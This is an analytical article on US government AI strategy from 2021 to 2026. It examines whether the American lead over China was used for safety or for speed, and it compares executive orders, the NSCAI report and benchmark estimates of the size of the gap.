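# US government AI strategy and the American lead in AI, 2021–2026

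## The argument that a lead allows caution, and the documents that invoked American leadership

Between 2021 and 2026, the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump published strategies that aimed for American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main rival. Biden's officials considered safeguards part of that leadership, while Trump's saw most rules as a threat to it.

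Most of the reasoning appears in four documents. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, published the earliest, *The Final Report*, in March 2021. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. His administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his White House published its AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025.

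US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The policies that matter most for safety concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since September 2026, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new name does not imply that machines surpass people.

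A lead is how far American AI is ahead of China's. It can be measured in time, model performance, chips or computing power, and these measures can differ. A country might be years ahead in chipmaking but only months ahead in models. Officials acted on a perceived lead, the one they said or assumed they had, regardless of what the measurements showed.

### From a lead to safety in three steps

The argument that a lead allows caution runs as follows.

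1. A country that is ahead can afford delay.
2. It will use that room for safety.
3. Therefore an American lead makes AI safer.

The argument that a lead allows caution depends on the size of the margin for safety, which is the time or capability a leader can give up for safety work without a rival overtaking it. Suppose American developers are six months ahead in model performance. A government test that delays a new model by 30 days would use a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day test would use half. If the lead were only two months, a 90-day test would use more than the whole lead. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a developer can train its next model while evaluators examine the last one. A fixed testing period then delays the whole release schedule once, rather than setting the developer further back with every model.

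Whether a government uses its lead for safety depends on what officials choose. Officials with a six-month lead could use the time for testing. They could also preserve the lead, or treat it as proof that light regulation works and remove more rules. Being ahead does not by itself favour any of these choices. The argument also assumes that the safety work succeeds and that less careful developers elsewhere do not undo the benefit. The public record offers little evidence on these last two points. This section examines the claim that a leading government uses its lead for safety, which can be tested because officials published both their measures and their reasons.

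The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum comes close to an official version of the argument. It states that American technological leadership also helps the rest of the world, because it lets "like-minded entities" work together to reduce the dangers of misuse and accidents. It does not mention delay, which would use up some of the lead. The memorandum also warns that the American "head start" was at risk, since competitors might soon invest resources that US developers could not match without government support. It therefore presents the lead as both good for safety and insecure, but does not specify how much of it the United States could safely give up.

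In the 2023 order, Biden described leadership more broadly, writing that it "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that effective leadership also means pioneering safeguards. This is a respectable view, but it makes the argument untestable, because if leading includes having safeguards, then leading makes AI safer by definition. The narrower sense of "lead" given above therefore leaves safeguards out.

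### What each kind of document can compel

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) could only make recommendations to the President and Congress. Its 2021 report had 16 chapters, along with draft legislation and a table of funding proposals that lawmakers were free to adopt or ignore.

The Action Plan has hardly more force of its own. Trump commissioned it in January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. AGORA's copy lists the measures under the repeated heading "Recommended Policy Actions", most of them with a lead agency. These recommendations take effect only when an agency acts on them, using the powers and money it already has.

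A president issues an executive order under the Constitution and existing statutes, and executive agencies must carry it out as far as the law and their budgets allow. Trump's January 2025 order ends with the usual limits, which leave agencies' statutory powers unchanged and prevent anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. Biden's 2023 order excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency," so it did not apply to them.

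A president can put a duty on a private company only if a statute already grants the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), he used it to compel developers of the most capable systems to share safety test results with the government before public release. Such a duty is weak because the next president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did.

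In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order was a step towards preemption, in which federal action overrides or blocks state laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that a year of attempts at preemption had produced an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute.

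A national security memorandum is similar to an executive order but is addressed to fewer recipients. Biden sent the 2024 memorandum to the vice president, cabinet secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others. He gave many of them deadlines of 90 or 180 days and added a classified annex. Pre-release testing, in which government evaluators examine a model before the public can use it, remained voluntary for AI companies.

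Companies can decline to take part in voluntary testing, but they must obey regulations, which agencies write under powers given by Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. Statutes take precedence over regulations, and only Congress can pass or amend them. The leading House bill at the end of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

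On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A signatory that ignores it breaks no regulation. But the law firm Arnold & Porter expects commitments of this sort to shape, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, WilmerHale, advises companies to check any voluntary commitment against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. These are forecasts by lawyers, whose job is to be cautious, but they are a reason to think that a voluntary commitment may carry some legal weight.

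### Chronology, March 2021 to December 2026

The dates for the dispute over state laws come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and those for chips and Congress in late 2026 come from Lau and colleagues. The August 2026 entry is based on CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and its September follow-up, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chip export rules date back to 2022, and the entries here cover only part of their history.

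| Date | Act | Kind of document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | The 2021 commission publishes its final report | Advice |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI | Executive order |
| 24 Oct 2024 | Biden signs the 2024 memorandum | National security memorandum |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Executive order |
| Jan 2025 | Trump orders a review of what agencies did under the 2023 order, and an action plan | Executive order |
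| June 2025 | Commerce renames its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Agency decision |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Vote on a bill |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the Action Plan | Non-binding plan |
| Dec 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Export licensing |
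| 11 Dec 2025 | Trump creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | Executive order |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Proposal to Congress |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of an order on model testing | Unsigned draft |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a shorter version, with voluntary testing | Executive order |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on preempting some state AI laws | Proposed policy statement |
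| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill |
| Aug 2026 | The White House completes its testing framework but does not publish it | Voluntary framework |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" and signs an accord with six companies | Executive order; voluntary accord |
| 3 Nov 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate | Election |
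| 16 Nov 2026 | Commerce restricts remote use of controlled chips by Chinese developers | Regulation |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand | Draft bill |
| Early Dec 2026 | Congress considers chip export limits for the annual defence bill | Draft bill |

### Telling caution from speed

Nearly every act in the table came with a reference to American leadership, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether a measure used the lead for caution or for speed. A measure uses the lead for caution if it slows frontier developers or the government or limits their capabilities, if officials intend it to reduce risk, and if they accept that burden because the country is ahead. It uses the lead for speed if officials remove such a burden and cite the country's lead, or the risk of losing it, as their reason. Officials may also believe the country is ahead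 but refuse to add a burden because they consider the lead too fragile.

The testing programme in the 2024 memorandum partly fits the argument that a lead allows caution. A perfect example of that argument would be an official saying that America was a year ahead and could therefore hold new models back for three months of testing. The Biden administration told the AI Safety Institute to build a lasting capacity to test frontier models before release, for risks that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting autonomously. The programme was plainly meant to reduce risk, and it required government staff and time from the developers that took part. But officials called testing infrastructure essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". They presented testing as a way to keep the lead, not as a precaution that the lead made possible.

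It is easier to illustrate the use of American leadership to justify speed. In his January 2025 order, Trump described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and revoked them so that the country could "retain global leadership". He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that stood in the way of American dominance, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

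On 21 May 2026, Trump cited the American lead as a reason against caution. He was due to sign an order that would have created a voluntary review, in which developers could submit their models to the government between 14 and 90 days before release. Hours beforehand, he called off the ceremony. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, reported that he told journalists, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". His worry had some basis. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former AI policy fellow on a Democratic-led Senate committee, called testing before release a "reasonable idea" in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, but said it could greatly hamper innovation and speed. Trump took the same position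 in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, wanted to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed his refusal to the contest with China, and ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) described him as unwilling to give up the American lead.

The outcome of the May episode shows why motive and effect should be judged separately. Twelve days after calling off the ceremony, Trump signed a very similar order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out any mandatory licence. The earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking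 voluntary review of new models* (2026). The June order is a small measure of caution in effect, because a developer that takes part gives up some time so that the government can look for dangerous cyber capabilities. But Trump did not justify it by saying that the lead allowed caution. In the opening lines he credited the lead to the country's talent and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities had changed minds in Washington.

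Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of motive. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for pulling the May draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign against the draft by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that build frontier models, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Both accounts may be true, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the decision was due to concern about China and how much to the pressure campaign.

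A policy's effects can also run counter to its motive. The Action Plan sought to free the private sector from "bureaucratic red tape", yet it also recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (the study of why a model produces the output it does) and on methods of controlling AI systems. That research could make models safer, though the plan justified it on the grounds that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

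## How large officials believed the lead was

Between 2021 and 2026, few officials gave a number for the size of the American lead in AI. Most described it in words, from "head start" to "very substantial".

### Official statements, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake America in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change". Alongside this forecast, the commission asked Congress to double non-defence funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Some commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from such spending, which gave them an interest in the warning but does not make it wrong. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and Safra Catz ran Oracle.

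The Biden administration put no figure on the "head start" described in its October 2024 memorandum, which was its main strategy for keeping the lead. Biden in effect asked for one by giving the director of the National Economic Council 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the competitive advantage of American AI companies. The assessment was due in April 2025, three months after he left office.

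DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed nearly as well as much more expensive American systems, and US technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wrote on X that the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the 2023 order, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies.

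In June 2025, Sacks said at an Amazon conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind the United States in AI. The White House later explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks also warned at the conference that too much regulation could let China take over the market.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sounded far more confident that September. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and credited Trump's Action Plan for the evaluation. On 21 May 2026, Trump claimed "a very substantial lead on AI" while explaining why he had just refused to sign the order on model testing (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

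Until 16 July, American policymakers and AI executives "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That day the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one test of coding.

### What evaluators measured

The smallest estimates of the gap come from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers and the votes produce a score similar to a chess rating. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compared the best model from each country. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The report expressed the 39-point difference as 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". In February 2025 only 5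 points had separated DeepSeek's R1 from OpenAI's o1, so the alarm over DeepSeek had some basis. The American lead had been much larger in May 2023, when it was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to The Next Web (2026).

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. It found that the best open models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026.

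CAISI, the government's own testing centre, reported a longer lag. On 1 May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

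CAISI rescales the abilities so that each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI measured the lag in months by finding when American developers had reached V4 Pro's level, which they did with GPT-5, released eight months before V4 Pro.

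By contrast, DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had chosen, put V4 Pro about level with American models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's results for the two models show how the choice of tests could produce this difference.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
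| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The gap is much wider on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, whose tasks are not public. Developers are less likely to have trained on those tasks, deliberately or by accident, so I would give these results more weight than the near-tie in mathematics.

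CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, whose secretary had already declared American dominance. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda, and noted that CAISI found a widening gap while the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant one. This is a fair reason for caution, but CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its next findings were less flattering to the United States. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, judged a Chinese model released in June to be level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber capabilities, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

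Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar narrowing. It estimated that leading open models, including GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the estimate had been six to ten months.

Kimi K3, the newest Chinese model, was still well behind American models at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it directly, although it had supposedly erased the American lead. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with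 six and seven of ten for the strongest American models. On a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, which the leading models did in about half the cases. The evaluators did not convert these results into a lead in months.

The American lead was much wider in resources than in models, so an official could truthfully call it large or small depending on the measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%, although the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford's 2025 index, but this measure leaves out much of Chinese state spending.

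### From index points to months

A gap in points becomes a gap in time once the yearly rate of progress is known. The frontier on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 8 points between open and closed models are worth:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Yet Epoch AI's direct measurement of the same lag is four months. The two figures can differ because scores jump when developers release new models. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and its successor scores 158 in May. An open model that reaches 150 in May is four months behind the first closed model to reach that score. But it is also 8 points behind the successor, and on the average trend 8 points represent almost seven months of progress.

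In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this problem: matching the trailing model to the nearest frontier model above it, to the nearest one below it, or to a smooth line drawn through all the results. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which is less sensitive to the date of a single release but can hide a recent change of pace. Eight points in four months would be a rate of 24 a year, so the shorter lag is the better estimate if progress sped up in 2026.

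Stanford's 2.7% gap, described as "effectively closed," can also be converted into time. The top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the remaining 39-point gap equals about five months. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two dates, but it falls within the range that Epoch AI and UK AISI found.

### Why the estimates disagree

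Percentages cause much of the confusion. Like chess ratings, Arena scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any predicted vote, but it would shrink Stanford's 2.7% gap to 1.6%. On the usual rating formula, the 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". If that figure refers to Arena, the claim of a record low is wrong, because Stanford HAI had recorded a gap of 0.4% in February 2025.

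Arena also measures which answers people like, and a developer can tune a model to please them. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a model may rank high partly because it has been adapted to the platform. This helps explain how Kimi K3 could lead a coding leaderboard and still fail at most of the hardest cyber tasks.

The lag between open and closed models can make China look further behind America than it is. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the best Chinese model may be closed. In March 2026 Dola-Seed, a closed Chinese model, scored 10 points higher on Arena than GLM-5, the best open model. That gap represents more than a month of progress at the pace above.

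Evaluators can also only test models that developers release or share with them. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 without a general release. When CAISI tested it for the July report, it scored 57% on an exploit-writing benchmark, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A ranking of public models alone would have understated the American lead. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell which country's developers are withholding more.

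Estimates of the lead also depend on when they are made, because the gap is smallest just after the trailing country releases a model and grows until its next release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's measure of model intelligence in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September as newer American models overtook it. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model was at least four months, and probably six, behind the leading closed models at its release. By late November, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

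Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months may misstate how much time the lead leaves for safety. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of this. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying, an American company that delays a release also delays when they can copy it, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. It is hard to know how much less. thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

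### Whether the claims followed what officials wanted

One cynical explanation for the official statements is that officials called the lead narrow when they wanted money or fewer rules, and wide when they wanted credit. The evidence best supports the part about money. The 2021 commission described a lead in danger and asked for billions of dollars. In a 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration similarly cited the threat from competitors to justify more computing power, easier entry for skilled foreigners and faster permits for data centres. Although it wanted fewer rules for construction, it also asked for more safety testing of models, so it did not treat a fragile lead as a reason to give up safeguards.

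The evidence for the part about credit comes mainly from Trump's officials. Lutnick claimed dominance while praising the Action Plan, but his claim went further than CAISI's evidence. CAISI had compared American models with three models from DeepSeek, so it could not show how far behind China's other developers were. The nearest equivalent under Biden is the 2024 memorandum, which praises the "unmatched vibrancy" of American AI but warns against taking it for granted. That is too little to test the part about credit under both presidents.

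The explanation does not hold for regulation, because people in Trump's circle opposed new rules whether they described the lead as narrow or wide. Sacks argued from a narrow lead in 2025 and again after Kimi K3, when he warned against slowing AI development with excessive regulation. He had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, though NDTV still gave him that title. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* relayed a columnist's view that the model could be a "gift" to American companies arguing against regulation. Trump, however, argued from a wide lead in May 2026 that the country should not risk new rules.

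Another, more innocent explanation for the changes in tone is that the gap itself changed. Officials sounded worried in January 2025, when Arena showed near parity, and Trump sounded confident in May 2026, three weeks after CAISI reported an eight-month lag. Sacks's June 2025 figure of three to six months fits less well, since UK AISI's estimate for most of that year was six to ten months. Still, officials could have found a respectable measurement to support nearly everything they said about the size of the lead.

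Officials did not compare the size of the lead with how much of it a review would use up. Even if the US had lost a full day of its lead for each day of review, the 90-day maximum in the order Trump refused to sign would have used up about three months of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated. At the low end of UK AISI's range, it would have used up three months out of four. The case against a long review is therefore strongest when the lead is small, but Trump argued against the review by saying that the lead was large.

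## Safety as a condition of leadership, 2021–2024

The 2021 commission and the Biden administration both wanted more safety work, but they did not justify it by saying that the country had months to spare. They connected safety with leadership in other ways, and it is easy to confuse three claims:

- Safety helps a country lead, because people adopt and pay for systems they trust.
- Leading lets a country set the rules, because others copy its standards or want its cooperation.
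- Leading gives a country time, because it can hold back a new system and still be ahead.

Only the claim about time is the argument that a lead allows caution. An official could believe the claims about trust and rules, spend heavily on testing, and still refuse any delay.

| Claim | 2021 commission | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety helps a country lead | Yes: nobody will use or fund unreliable systems | Weakly: "responsible innovation" will help the country lead | Yes: testing helps to preserve leadership |
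| Leading lets it set the rules | Yes: the US should lead work on standards for military AI | Yes: the US should promote its safeguards abroad | Yes: US leadership helps like-minded countries reduce risks |
| Leading gives it time | No: its leaders thought the room for manoeuvre was shrinking | No | Only a hint: a leader avoids "strategic surprise" |

### Testing in order to win

According to NSCAI's *Preface*, Congress asked the commission for ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Congress did not ask whether development should slow down, but the law that created the commission listed ethical concerns and the risks of military use among the subjects to study, so the 15 commissioners could have recommended restraint. They instead agreed unanimously on what they called "a strategy for winning the AI era".

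The NSCAI commissioners based their main argument for safety on "justified confidence", a phrase from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, people need good grounds for trusting a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The commission's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* warned that if AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably with serious consequences, leaders and operators will reject them, and the systems will lose both their funding from Congress and the support of the public.

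On this view, testing helps the country keep a military advantage that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thought it could lose within ten years. Tests expose faults, which engineers can then fix. Commanders who have seen good results rely on the systems, and Congress funds more of them, so the armed forces adopt AI sooner.

The commission thought existing tests were inadequate for this. AI systems could fail suddenly at the limits of their abilities, and engineers had trouble telling where those limits were. The commission called for an entirely new kind of testing, which would continue throughout a system's life, and for research to help users understand whether a system was working as intended. It also wanted every national security department and every branch of the armed forces to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense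 Department had at the time.

The commissioners admitted that acceptable performance often depends on accepting some risk, and wrote that the people in charge must decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence".

A simple calculation shows how this decision affects speed. Suppose testers run a system n times under realistic conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. They need roughly 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000. If each trial takes an hour on a single test range, 3,000 trials take about four months of round-the-clock testing.

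With ten ranges, the same trials would take less than two weeks. The commission asked for more testing capacity, including physical and virtual ranges. Spending more on ranges can therefore prevent much of the delay that testing would otherwise cause, which helps explain how the commission could ask for both more testing and faster adoption. But extra ranges do not help with faults that appear only after months of use.

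The argument from confidence covers only failures that make users lose trust in a system. A general who finds that a targeting system misidentifies his own vehicles will stop using it. But a chatbot that helps one user in a million plan a biological attack may work perfectly for everyone else, who then have little reason to abandon it. The commission was writing mainly about systems that the government would operate itself, so its argument is weaker for the frontier models that companies later sold to the public. Even in war, the argument doesn't cover harm to civilians, since they do not decide whether an army buys a faulty weapon.

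### Autonomous weapons and talks with rivals

Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without a person choosing each one. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concluded that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use and engineers design and test them properly. The commission trusted the Defense Department's existing procedures to ensure this, and found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous ones.

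The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. They also had no way to verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to a weapon's code, which no country was likely to allow. The commission expected Russia and China to make commitments they would not keep, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. The commission left open limits on specific technologies if states could verify them.

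These reasons do not depend on which country is ahead. A country with a large lead would have as much trouble inspecting foreign code as one that is behind. The commission did not consider whether American superiority might allow the United States to restrain itself safely even if rivals cheated.

Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's view with that of human rights and arms control advocates, who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be used in compliance with the laws of war. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argued that the commission could have examined the danger to civilians more closely, since these weapons are inherently unpredictable and their users do not choose a specific target.

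The commission's own account of military competition supports these critics. It warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favour fast-reacting designs that leave people little time to oversee them. It worried mainly about Russia and China, but it also urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI warfare by 2025, only four years after its report. American officers would feel the same pressure, and the commission relied on better testing and the Pentagon's procedures to resist it.

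The commission did recommend a firm limit for nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear strike, and to press Russia and China to make the same promise. Although nobody could verify such promises, the commission thought they would help, because a country has less reason to automate its own launch system if it trusts others not to automate theirs.

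The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when it is sure that the other will keep its word. The distinction matters for any agreement on AI safety because public promises can be enough in an assurance game, whereas a prisoner's dilemma usually calls for inspections and penalties.

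The commission also proposed talks on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first. It wanted the existing US security dialogue with Russia to cover AI, and it wanted an equivalent dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. American officials would use the talks to explain how an unsafe AI system could start a conflict by accident and to stress the need for rigorous testing.

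NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* recommended a second channel with China for subjects such as climate change and public health, separate from talks about escalation so that the wider politics of the relationship would not disrupt those talks. It also said that investment at home would let the United States cooperate with China "from a position of strength".

This is a version of the claim that leading lets a country set the rules. The commission made the same claim about military AI. It thought the United States should lead efforts to reduce the risks because of its technical expertise and military power. Such strength is useful in negotiations whether or not the stronger side ever slows down.

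### Why the commission did not recommend slowing down

The executive summary, which sets out the commission's main recommendations, does not propose slowing AI development. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* fairly took speed to be the report's central message. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work urged Americans to "embrace the AI competition" and predicted that competition would speed up innovation.

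They also quoted former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who had observed that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that by the time they know enough, the chance has often gone. Schmidt and Work concluded that America's "room for maneuver is shrinking" and that it had to make big decisions now, though the same observation could support buying time to learn. They did not discuss delay, which fits their view of the American lead. They already considered China a peer in many areas of AI, and if they were right, America had little time to spare.

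Another reason for the commission to hurry was its belief that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Compounding alone, however, does not make a short pause set a developer back by more than the length of the pause. If a developer whose capability doubles every year pauses for three months and then resumes at the old rate, it will always be three months behind where it would have been, although the gap in performance will keep growing.

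A pause delays progress by more than its own length if it also slows later work, for example because researchers or customers leave for a rival and do not come back. This is a real possibility. Schmidt and Work wrote that few people have the talent for AI breakthroughs, and called the shortage of skilled staff the government's most conspicuous AI deficit.

### The eight principles of the 2023 order

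Biden gave safety more weight for its own sake. In the order's statement of purpose, he wrote that AI had potential for both "promise and peril", and that gaining the benefits required reducing the risks. The risks he named included fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security.

He then argued that the "rapid speed" of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead in this moment". The commission had found its urgency in China's ambitions. Biden found his in the technology itself, and he did not name China in either the statement of purpose or the principles that follow it. Those eight principles, which federal agencies had to follow, cover:

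1. safety and security, including tests before systems go into use;
2. responsible innovation, competition and collaboration;
3. support for workers;
4. equity and civil rights;
5. protection of consumers;
6. privacy and civil liberties;
7. the government's own use of AI, and the staff to manage it;
8. global leadership, including on safeguards.
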